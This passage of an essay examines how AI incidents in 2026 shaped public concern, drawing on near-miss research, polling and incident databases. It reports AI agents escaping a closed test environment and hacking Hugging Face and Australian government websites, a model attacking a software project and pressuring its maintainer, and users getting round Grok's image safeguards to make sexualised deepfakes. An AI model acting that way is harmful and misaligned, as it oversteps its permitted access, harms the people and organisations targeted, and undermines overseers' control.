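Nobody has measured well whether the deaths made people more afraid of AI. Pollsters were not regularly asking about chatbots and self-harm before 2024, so there is no baseline for working out how much of any rise in concern lasted. The new rules are mostly about children and companion chatbots, which suggests that legislators saw a child-safety problem. A parent could support all of them without worrying about AI in hospitals or the army. Even so, these deaths have probably held attention longer than any other AI harm with so few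 confirmed victims.

### Grok's images of real people

In the Grok scandal, the images themselves were the harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that the targets included prominent women and minors. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

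Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and the Philippines soon followed. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X limited public image generation to paying users, and France's AI ambassador, Clara Chappaz, called this a "scam" (Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026)). X then promised stronger safeguards, and all three Asian governments had restored access by early February.

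Governments ended the blocks because they accepted xAI's promise, but the images continued. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described a *WIRED* investigation that had found more of them. Users had learned to get around the restrictions with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

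The scandal had far more victims than the chatbot suicides, many of them children, but fewer became recognisable to the public. Newspapers couldn't print the worst images, and most victims had good reason to stay anonymous. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, did come forward, and sued xAI in January. Her connection to Musk made her case likely to attract coverage, but also easy to treat as celebrity news.

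The courts brought the subject back, as they had with the chatbots. In May SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, told potential investors it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok, InternetUA reports. On 23 November two state attorneys general sued, arguing that Musk's businesses had harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards in Grok's design (AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026)). The states were Virginia and Oregon (Outlook India's *Weak Safeguards Were A Feature* (2026)). Ten months is a long time for a technology scandal to last, but people mostly blamed Musk's companies. Other chatbots refused similar requests, so rivals could distance themselves from Grok much as Waymo had from Cruise.

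### What would people see if an AI failed inside a computer?

An AI agent that breaks into a network or deletes records leaves nothing obvious to film. Photographers can only record the effects, which may look trivial. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and pictures of blue error screens in airports were published worldwide. The pictures were memorable, but stranded passengers and a company most people had never heard of gave people little to fear.

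Text may be the closest substitute for a photograph of such a failure. The most disturbing evidence in the teenagers' cases was what the chatbots had written, which anyone could read and imagine on their own child's screen. A log of an AI agent planning to deceive its supervisors could have a similar effect, particularly if it was short and in plain English. But a company can respond to a quotation by releasing more of the record. OpenAI replied to the Raine family's lawsuit that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Readers can't settle such a dispute just by looking at the text, the way viewers could with the video of the police killing of George Floyd.

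The other possibility is a person hurt by the failure. In September 2020 criminals disabled the computers of a hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. News reports around the world described her as perhaps the first person killed by a ransomware attack. German prosecutors later concluded that the delay had probably made no difference, because she was already too ill to save. If an AI attacked a hospital, people would very likely have to ask again whether the attack caused a death, since patients are already sick, and the answer could take months. A television drama could eventually make the victims familiar to the public, as one did for the victims of the Horizon software, but that took more than twenty years.

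## Do near misses raise or lower concern?

A near miss has no victims and usually leaves nothing to film. People who learn of one often conclude that the risk is smaller than they had thought. The best evidence for this comes from experiments by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, who study how people and organisations make decisions. They define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but didn't, because of luck. Their central finding is that people tend to treat a lucky outcome as evidence that the situation was safe.

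### The lucky mission manager

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked people to rate an imaginary manager in charge of launching an unmanned spacecraft. Short of time, the manager had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without a peer review. Each participant read one of three endings:

- **Success:** the spacecraft worked normally.
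- **Near miss:** the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft could still send back its data because of the way it happened to be aligned with the Sun.
- **Failure:** the flaw caused the same problem, the alignment was unlucky, and the mission was lost.

Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but significantly lower after the failure. The manager had made the same decisions in all three cases, and the near miss differed from the failure only in the position of the Sun. The students who took part made the same mistake as the NASA employees and contractors.

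Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Those who had heard that the rover had come through similar conditions unharmed were more willing to drive and felt the risk was lower.

Research on hurricanes gave similar results. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found that people were less likely to buy flood insurance for an imaginary house if they had read that it escaped earlier storms by chance. This was true of a sample from the general public and of people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. A second study asked about evacuating and varied the stated probability of hurricane damage. People with near-miss information were still less inclined to leave.

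It is sometimes reasonable to feel safer after a narrow escape. Suppose you think your house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 5% chance of serious damage in a big storm, or fragile, with a 40% chance. You would then estimate a 22.5% chance of serious damage in the next storm. If the house comes through three big storms without serious damage, the odds that it is sturdy rise to about four to one, and your estimate should fall to about 12%. But this reasoning only works if you are unsure how strong the house is. The participants in the evacuation study had been told the probability of damage, so they had much less to learn from past storms. The spacecraft's near miss was a reason for more concern, because it proved that the flaw was real.

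### "It held" and "it almost happened"

A near miss can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) distinguishes "resilient" near misses, in which people notice that the disaster did not occur and conclude that the system worked, from "vulnerable" ones, in which people notice that the disaster almost occurred.

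A small change in the description moved people from one reading to the other. Participants who read that earlier hurricanes had left their house undamaged became less willing to evacuate. Others read the same thing, but also that a tree had crushed a neighbour's car. This extra detail cancelled the false reassurance and encouraged them to take precautions, even though their own house was just as undamaged. The same pattern appeared in scenarios about Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

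All these people were making hypothetical decisions, usually minutes after reading a paragraph, but data from real airlines show a similar pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other companies' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

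Three Mile Island shows that people can interpret the same near miss in opposite ways. Supporters of nuclear power credited the safety systems, while opponents credited luck. Luck was easy to believe in because part of the core had melted. The failed attempt to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit in 2009 was just as clearly a narrow escape, but terrorism was already a familiar fear, and its salience rose only briefly.

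### Foam, false alarms and the year-2000 bug

Foam had been coming loose during shuttle launches for more than twenty years before a piece of it destroyed the space shuttle *Columbia*. NASA's original rules said that no debris should hit the shuttle during launch. The board that investigated the accident found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Engineers repaired the damage after each flight, and managers gradually came to see foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece dented a ring at the base of a booster rocket, and NASA flew again the next month.

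*Columbia* launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of foam from the same part of the fuel tank hit its left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage from orbit, but managers refused. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Each safe return had made the next foam strike look more acceptable, although nobody had found out how large a piece the wing could withstand. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this habit in her study of the *Challenger* disaster, and called it the "normalization of deviance".

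The foam strikes reassured people who could have acted on them. The general public mostly didn't know about them, which is common with near misses, especially nuclear ones. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. The public did not hear of it until the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, and people remembered Petrov mainly as a hero.

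Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because some false alarms became public almost immediately. In November 1979 somebody fed a training exercise into the American air defence command's live computers, and they showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported it within days. Officials built a separate site for testing software, and Congress looked into the warning system. Fear of nuclear war did grow in the early 1980s, but the arms race and the hostility between the two governments are better explanations than the false alarm.

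Even the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the most famous nuclear near miss, did not keep nuclear war salient. For days, people did not know whether they were about to die. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), the historian Paul Boyer cites polls in which 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959 and only 16% did in 1964. There is no figure from just before the crisis, so we can't tell how much it raised concern or how much of that increase faded. The treaty also gave people a reason to relax, and other issues competed for their attention. Still, if a week of terror did not keep nuclear war among the public's top concerns for two years, a near miss that people only read about afterwards is unlikely to do so.

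The year-2000 bug is a different case because people deliberately prevented much of the harm. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they would read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars, by most estimates, finding and fixing the affected code. Few serious failures followed on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the problem had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money. This pattern, in which a precaution looks less necessary the better it works, is sometimes called the preparedness paradox.

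The economist John Quiggin, one of the sceptics, pointed out that countries that had done little about the Y2K bug, such as Italy, also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and used foreign software that others had already fixed. Some unrepaired systems did fail, including a hospital computer in Sheffield that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so that more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The danger was probably real, and some of the spending was probably wasteful. But nobody could test what would have happened without the repairs, so each side could keep its view.

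### The Chinese ship

The clearest AI near miss so far came to light in September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report that had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

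*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public sources and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst went back to AI to write this up in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made a bad guess look like ordinary, checked work. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

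Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation was due to start, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped write it, and they called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

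It is hard to judge how close this came to a war, because that phrase is one anonymous person's opinion. A precedent from 1993 is reassuring. The United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found nothing. China was furious, but there was no fighting. That mistake involved no chatbot, so bad intelligence about Chinese cargo is not a new problem. But an armed boarding at sea, without permission and during a war, would have been much more dangerous than an agreed search in port.

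It is also unclear whether the ship incident was a near miss in Dillon and Tinsley's sense. It was if the error was caught by luck, because one official happened to get suspicious, but not if somebody always checks the intelligence before a boarding, since then a safeguard worked. CNN reported that the military has no single standard for verifying what AI produces, which makes luck more likely. Novak (2026), in *'Almost Started a War'*, reports that one of CNN's sources also described the error as part of a trend.

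### Did anybody care?

Ten days later, the journalist Sam Biddle complained in The Intercept that hardly anyone did. His article, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), contrasted the silence with the panic over "rogue" AI. That month, AI researchers' warnings about human extinction and disclosures that AI agents had broken into other companies' networks during tests had helped set off a flurry of proposals for regulation. Biddle argued that a real route to nuclear war had meanwhile opened up with humans in charge at every step, and that few people were questioning the Pentagon.

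The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, both long-standing critics of the AI industry, made much the same complaint in the Guardian on 1 October. In the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), they wrote that the incident had not moved lawmakers to call for regulation, as fear of rogue AI had, or led to widespread news coverage warning the public about the military's reliance on unreliable chatbots.

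The complaints are somewhat exaggerated. Raw Story's *‘Truly alarming’* (2026) described alarm and outrage across social media on the day the story broke, and technology sites, shipping publications and foreign newspapers covered it. Biddle, Gebru and Bender also wanted readers to worry less about superintelligence and more about present-day systems, so the neglect of this story suited their argument. No published poll appears to have included a question about the ship, so nobody knows whether the incident changed public concern about AI. The complaints fairly describe a burst of attention that didn't lead to hearings, bills or further revelations.

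### Why was there so little follow-up?

The lack of footage is the weakest explanation. There was no footage of the boarding party or of officials cancelling the operation, but there was also none of the agents' break-ins, which got politicians' attention in the same month.

Competing news probably drew attention away from CNN's report on the ship for the first few days. Novak noted that on the day it was published, President Trump announced that he was banning CNN and two other outlets from the White House, and Bloomberg published its investigation of the Minab school strike. Novak could not tell whether the ban was related to the ship story, but Trump called the banned outlets "fake news", which gave his supporters a reason to disbelieve the report.

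Other events might have kept attention on the incident. China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington on 24 September, and The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* mentioned that he and the US president were expected to discuss AI. The summit could have been an occasion to ask about the ship the US had nearly boarded, but presumably neither government wanted to disrupt the meeting.

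Secrecy and reliance on one news organisation explain more. CNN had four sources, but Gebru and Bender acknowledged that no other major outlet had verified its report. Most other coverage repeated CNN. Reporters had no named ship, exact date, known cargo or identified chatbot to pursue, and no official would confirm anything. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins themselves, so nobody needed to wonder whether they had happened. Because of the secrecy, the public also heard of the danger months after it had passed. The incident barely met Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, because some officials had known about it since the spring.

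The happy ending must have helped limit the alarm, but the experiments on near misses don't neatly explain the reaction. Most headlines used words such as "nearly", "almost" and "close call". Such wording made people more cautious in Tinsley's studies, but it seems to have had little effect here. One possible reason is that people in those studies had to decide whether to leave their own homes, while newspaper readers had no such decision to make about a ship in the Middle East.

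Details of the story could still lead readers to conclude that "it held". The Jerusalem Post wrote that the special operations analyst had discovered that AI had generated the report, but in CNN's account the analyst had used the chatbot and other officials discovered it. The Jerusalem Post's mistaken version makes the episode sound more like a routine check. In *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, the essayist Kelly Hayes (2026) encouraged the opposite reading, writing that a war had almost begun because "a machine was wrong, and human beings believed it".

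The happy ending can't be the whole explanation, since the break-ins also did little damage. Another explanation, which the critics come close to giving, is that the error was so ordinary. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* opened by remarking that everybody who uses AI knows it sometimes produces false results. A reader who has seen a chatbot invent a restaurant may learn something alarming about the military from the ship incident, but nothing new about chatbots. An agent breaking into a stranger's network without being told to has much higher signal value, because most people didn't know that AI could do that.

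If so, public concern may be a poor guide to which AI failures are the most dangerous. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists two weeks after CNN's report, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could bring about a nuclear war without doing anything surprising. AI could amplify the blind spots in leaders' thinking, speed up a crisis and overwhelm decision-makers with information. Poll questions can also leave out such errors. Quinnipiac's poll offered a choice between human misuse and autonomous agents, and an analyst who trusts an AI's wrong answer fits neither.

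The lack of official confirmation and the familiarity of chatbot mistakes seem the two best explanations for the low attention, but they are hard to separate using a single case. If the Pentagon confirmed the story and released the false report, reporters would have something to pursue. If attention still stayed low, secrecy would no longer be a good explanation, and the familiarity of the mistake would look much more important.

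## Can many smaller incidents do the work of one catastrophe?

A series of small incidents can change opinion as much as a disaster can, though usually only if people come to see the incidents as one problem. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship was a single story with no follow-up. The several break-ins by AI agents that came to light in the same months also did little damage, but each gave reporters a reason to return to the earlier ones. The AI incidents of 2026 had some of the features that such a series needs to change opinion, but polls up to October show no clear jump in concern that they could have caused, and hardly any salience for AI as an issue.

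### One shock or a slow build-up?

The idea that a shock breaks a stable policy is usually called punctuated equilibrium, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They noticed that policy on many subjects hardly changes for decades and then changes a great deal within a few years. During the stable decades, a small circle of officials, companies and friendly legislators controls policy on the subject, and nearly everyone else accepts the circle's description of it, such as that nuclear power provides cheap, clean electricity. A shock can discredit that description. Other committees, courts and state governments then demand a say, which attracts more attention, and the circle loses control.

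Australia's 1996 gun reforms followed both a catastrophe and a series of smaller incidents. On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania, and twelve days later the federal and state governments agreed on much stricter rules. Australia had suffered several other mass shootings in the previous decade, and officials had already discussed many of the measures. In nuclear power, one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases, American support and reactor orders were also falling years before the accident at Three Mile Island.

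In later work, Jones and Baumgartner gave the build-up of mistakes a larger role. They argue that governments receive far more warnings than they can deal with, so they ignore most of them. Mistakes accumulate until policy is badly out of line with reality, and then governments over-correct. On this account, a modest incident can set off a large change if enough has gone wrong before it.

A single shock and an accumulation of incidents are hard to tell apart afterwards, because both end in a sudden change. If only the shock matters, the response should depend on how bad the event was, but if incidents accumulate, the same event should get a bigger response late in a series than early in it. Kingdon's air crashes fit accumulation, and so does the 2023 jump in Americans' fear of self-driving cars, which no single famous crash explains.

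### How one story makes room for the next

Smaller incidents can add up through news coverage. In *Two Faces of Media Attention*, Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave (2014) define a "media storm" as coverage of a subject that rises by at least 150% in a week, takes up at least a fifth of front-page news, and stays high for at least a week. They think storms sustain themselves because editors are more willing to run stories connected to a subject already in the news, and because news organisations copy one another.

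Older evidence also suggests that a spectacular event lowers the bar for reporting similar ones. Hans Mathias Kepplinger and Johanna Habermeier found in 1995 that after such an event, German newspapers ran more stories about similar events, although these had not become more common. The same thing happened in the United States in February 2023, after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. For weeks, national outlets reported derailments that would normally have made only the local news. They had many to choose from, because the United States has more than a thousand derailments a year, and the coverage could have given readers the impression that trains had suddenly become more dangerous.

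A media storm also seems to affect politicians more than the same number of stories spread over a year. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues found in 2017 that Congress held more hearings on a subject during a storm than the volume of coverage alone would predict. Timing therefore matters a good deal, since a minor incident that might get no coverage a year later can be national news if it becomes public during a storm.

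### George Floyd and the school shootings

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a black man, by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes while a bystander filmed. Police killings had not become more frequent, with American police shooting and killing about 1,000 people a year since at least 2015, and several earlier killings had also led to large protests. But more Americans now saw the killings as a sign of a broader problem. In a *Washington Post*-ABC News poll after the deaths of Michael Brown and Eric Garner in 2014, 43% held this view. In June 2020, 69% said the same of Floyd's death.

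Tyler Reny and Benjamin Newman (2021) measured the change in opinion with a very large daily survey that was already running when the protests began. Opinions of the police fell sharply, and more people said that black Americans faced discrimination. Most of this change was among liberals and people with little racial prejudice. Conservatives and more prejudiced people changed their minds slightly and briefly, or not at all. The protests followed the video within a day, so the study can't separate their effects.

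Much of the effect soon faded. In Pew's polls, support for the Black Lives Matter movement fell from 67% in June 2020 to 55% that September and 51% in 2023. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who named race relations as the country's top problem fell from 19% in June 2020, the most since 1968, to 4% by May 2026.

School shootings should be an even better example of accumulation, since people already see them as a pattern. Gallup has asked for decades whether laws on firearm sales should be stricter.

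| Shooting | Wanted stricter laws before | Just after | Later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 (26 killed at the school) | 43% (2011) | 58% | 49% (October 2013) | 0.4 |
| Parkland, February 2018 (17 killed) | 60% | 67% | 61% (October 2018) | 0.14 |
| Uvalde, May 2022 (21 killed) | 52% | 66% | 56% (October 2023) | 0.29 |

If the shootings had a cumulative effect on public opinion, each rise in support for stricter gun laws should have started from a higher level than the last. Support did start higher before Parkland than before Sandy Hook, but by 2021 it had fallen back to 52%, and it has never come near its 1990 level of 78%. The later readings come at different intervals, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. A month after Uvalde, Congress passed a gun law that was modest but still its most significant in almost thirty years. The issue's salience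 is close to zero, with fewer than 0.5% of respondents naming guns as the top problem in every Gallup poll on the question from November 2025 to May 2026.

The best explanation for the difference is that Floyd's death changed what many people believed about the earlier killings. A new school shooting is less likely to do this because most Americans decided long ago, largely along party lines, whether guns are to blame. Repeated incidents seem to have more effect while people are still deciding what the incidents have in common. Most people have not yet formed a view of AI agents, so in this respect a series of AI incidents has more potential to produce lasting concern than another school shooting.

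### The agent break-ins of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the first major break-in in July, though ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) dates the announcement to August. About 700 of its AI agents had got out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first. Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (2026) reports that by late September, models from Anthropic and Google had also carried out break-ins. Google's Gemini did so during a security test.

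On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that publishes health statistics. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) called this the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent. The agent had been looking up public health spending for an internal OpenAI test. It opened non-public files and wrote files to the server, but investigators had found no sign that it saw personal information.

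Albanese was at least as angry about the delay as about the hack. The break-in happened on 18 June, and OpenAI found it in August. The company told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the break-in, in an email to a generic public address. Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was "way too long", and promised legal consequences.

On 2 October OpenAI, which had already apologised for the first Australian case, disclosed a second. An agent had obtained summary statistics about fires from a parks agency in New South Wales, again probably in June. The state government had found out only the day before.

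Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer during a test in July. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. It said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

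None of these cases caused any known injuries. In Australia the damage got smaller from one disclosure to the next, yet an American television network still covered the loss of some fire statistics there. The network probably would not have covered that story if it had been the first. This looks like the lower bar for coverage that Boydstun and colleagues describe.

The series of disclosures also made the problem seem to be growing, which the evidence doesn't establish. Both Australian break-ins seem to have happened in June, and OpenAI found both in the same review of what it called "misaligned model activity". But the public heard about them separately in the autumn, more than a week apart. Some coverage also exaggerated the harm. According to the line under Hall's headline, the agent had accessed "health care records", although OpenAI had found no evidence that it opened any patient's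 records.

Agents from three leading developers all did something similar, which could still matter more than the number of incidents. Rivals can't easily distance themselves the way Waymo did from Cruise, so people have more reason to blame the technology. Officials have so far mostly blamed OpenAI, however, and Rajesh Veeraraghavan, a Georgetown professor whom Hall interviewed, thought that responsibility should rest solely with the companies that made the agents. President Trump announced a new "AI Force" but went on calling fears of AI a "hoax", ABC News reported.

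### What moved in the polls, and when?

The largest recorded rise in Americans' concern about AI happened without an accident. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread. It has barely changed since, according to McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Other pollsters have shorter series. Gallup asks each year whether AI does more harm than good, as reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), and Quinnipiac asks a similar question about people's daily lives. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports responses to a monthly question about AI's effect on society. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys, including Quinnipiac's from March.

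| Answer | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (McClain and Park) | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

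Only the last two rows could show any effect of the break-ins, because Pew and Gallup finished interviewing before OpenAI's first announcement. Quinnipiac found almost no change between March and September. The Reuters/Ipsos figure for September was the highest since the question was first asked in March, but the 3-point rise is within the margin of error. That poll also ended three days before Albanese spoke.

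The questions may have missed some of the reaction. A hacked statistics website doesn't affect anyone's daily life, so a person could find it alarming and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as in March. Questions about autonomous AI would be more suitable, but most have no earlier results for comparison. For example, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but we can't tell whether fewer would have said so in June.

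Comparing different pollsters' results on the speed of AI development can easily suggest a false trend. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% told Fox News in January 2026 that AI was moving too quickly. In May, 71% told YouGov that it was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In late September, days after the first Australian disclosure, 64% gave a similar answer in an AP-NORC poll (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The results probably differ because the three pollsters asked different samples in different ways, not because the break-ins calmed people down. The January and May polls do show that most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before they had heard of any break-in.

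Views of AI were also shifting within age groups before the disclosures. Pew's total stayed flat, but between 2023 and 2026 the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup found a similar rise in negative views among young people, 47% of whom now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

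Party differences have grown too. From 2023 to 2026, the share of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44% (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*). In September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). This pattern resembles what Reny and Newman found after Floyd's death, when the people who changed their minds were mostly those already inclined to. The gap may also reflect who is in the White House, as views of pandemic preparedness seem to. If it keeps growing, each new AI incident could confirm what both sides already think, as school shootings do.

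### Concerned, but voting on something else

Few Americans treat AI as a leading political issue, even when they say they are worried about it. In Gallup's polls from November 2025 to May 2026, no more than 1% in any month named advances in computers or technology as the country's top problem. The figure was still about 1% in September, after several of the disclosures. In AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), about seven in ten mentioned at least one economic issue when asked for their priorities for 2026. The importance of inflation reached a new high at the start of October, while the Australian break-ins were in the news (YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026)). At the end of the month, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were the top issues in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

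Gallup's open question probably understates the salience of AI somewhat. A person who fears losing a job to AI may well answer "unemployment", which Gallup counts as an economic problem. But only 1% to 3% gave that answer in those months, so it can't include many people whose main worry is AI.

People may also expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% thought that AI would reduce American jobs over the next ten years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27% of workers feared technology would make their own job obsolete. In May, Americans split almost evenly between being very, somewhat, slightly and not at all worried about the jobs they and their families depend on (YouGov, 2026). The agent break-ins are even more remote from most people's lives, because the victims were a technology company, a software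 project and two foreign government agencies.

### Too many causes at once

Even a clear jump in the September polls would have been hard to attribute to the break-ins. That month, AI company insiders publicly warned about human extinction, and the companies called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of those calls. A midterm campaign was also under way, and people were arguing about data centres near their homes.

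Fear of unemployment was also rising independently. The share of workers who feared their jobs would become obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. Pew found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Fear of unemployment is the most plausible explanation for the change among young adults, who are just starting their careers and whose expectations of job losses have risen especially fast.

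The causes also strengthened each other, so a researcher can't simply separate their effects. Many people would have taken the insiders' warnings less seriously if agents had not just broken into real computers, and the break-ins would have received less attention without the warnings. The nearest thing to a solution would be a survey that happens to be running when an incident becomes public, as one was when an Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg. This would work best if the incident were disclosed in a month with little other news.

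### Which incidents never enter the record?

Incidents can't accumulate in the public mind if nobody hears of them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel with six filters between a harm and a public database of AI incidents:

1. **Detection:** the harm happens, and somebody could notice it.
2. **Attribution:** somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
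3. **Recording:** somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure:** the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture:** the database picks up the report.
6. **Scope:** the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The losses compound with each filter. If, for example, 70% of incidents got through each one, only about 12% would get through all six (0.7 to the sixth power).

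The Australian break-ins nearly failed at the first two filters. New South Wales apparently learned of its case only because OpenAI reported it, more than three months late. Without OpenAI's review, the two governments might never have known that an AI agent had broken in. The law does little to make such incidents public. California requires the largest AI developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control, but not to the public. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators, who have no duty to share the reports. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found no other rules anywhere that required AI-specific incident reports, except a New York law that takes effect in 2027.

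The filters make some kinds of harm more likely to be recorded than others. A chatbot response that shocks an American user, or a fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates, will very likely be recorded. Mengesha and colleagues contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the case, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. The Horizon scandal stayed out of sight for years in much the same way.

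The record can also overstate the number of incidents. The OECD's database held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when the paper appeared. It groups news stories automatically, but only within four days of each other, so a later article about an old case can become a new entry. A search for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, returned 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues were left with one case in 2024 and three in 2025.

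They also estimated that chatbots responded badly to Americans who raised suicide or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. These numbers are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users to every other chatbot. If they are even approximately right, stories about dangerous chatbots increased in a year when each of these conversations became less likely to go badly, and almost all of the conversations that went badly stayed private.

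## Do films and prior warnings shape how an event is understood?

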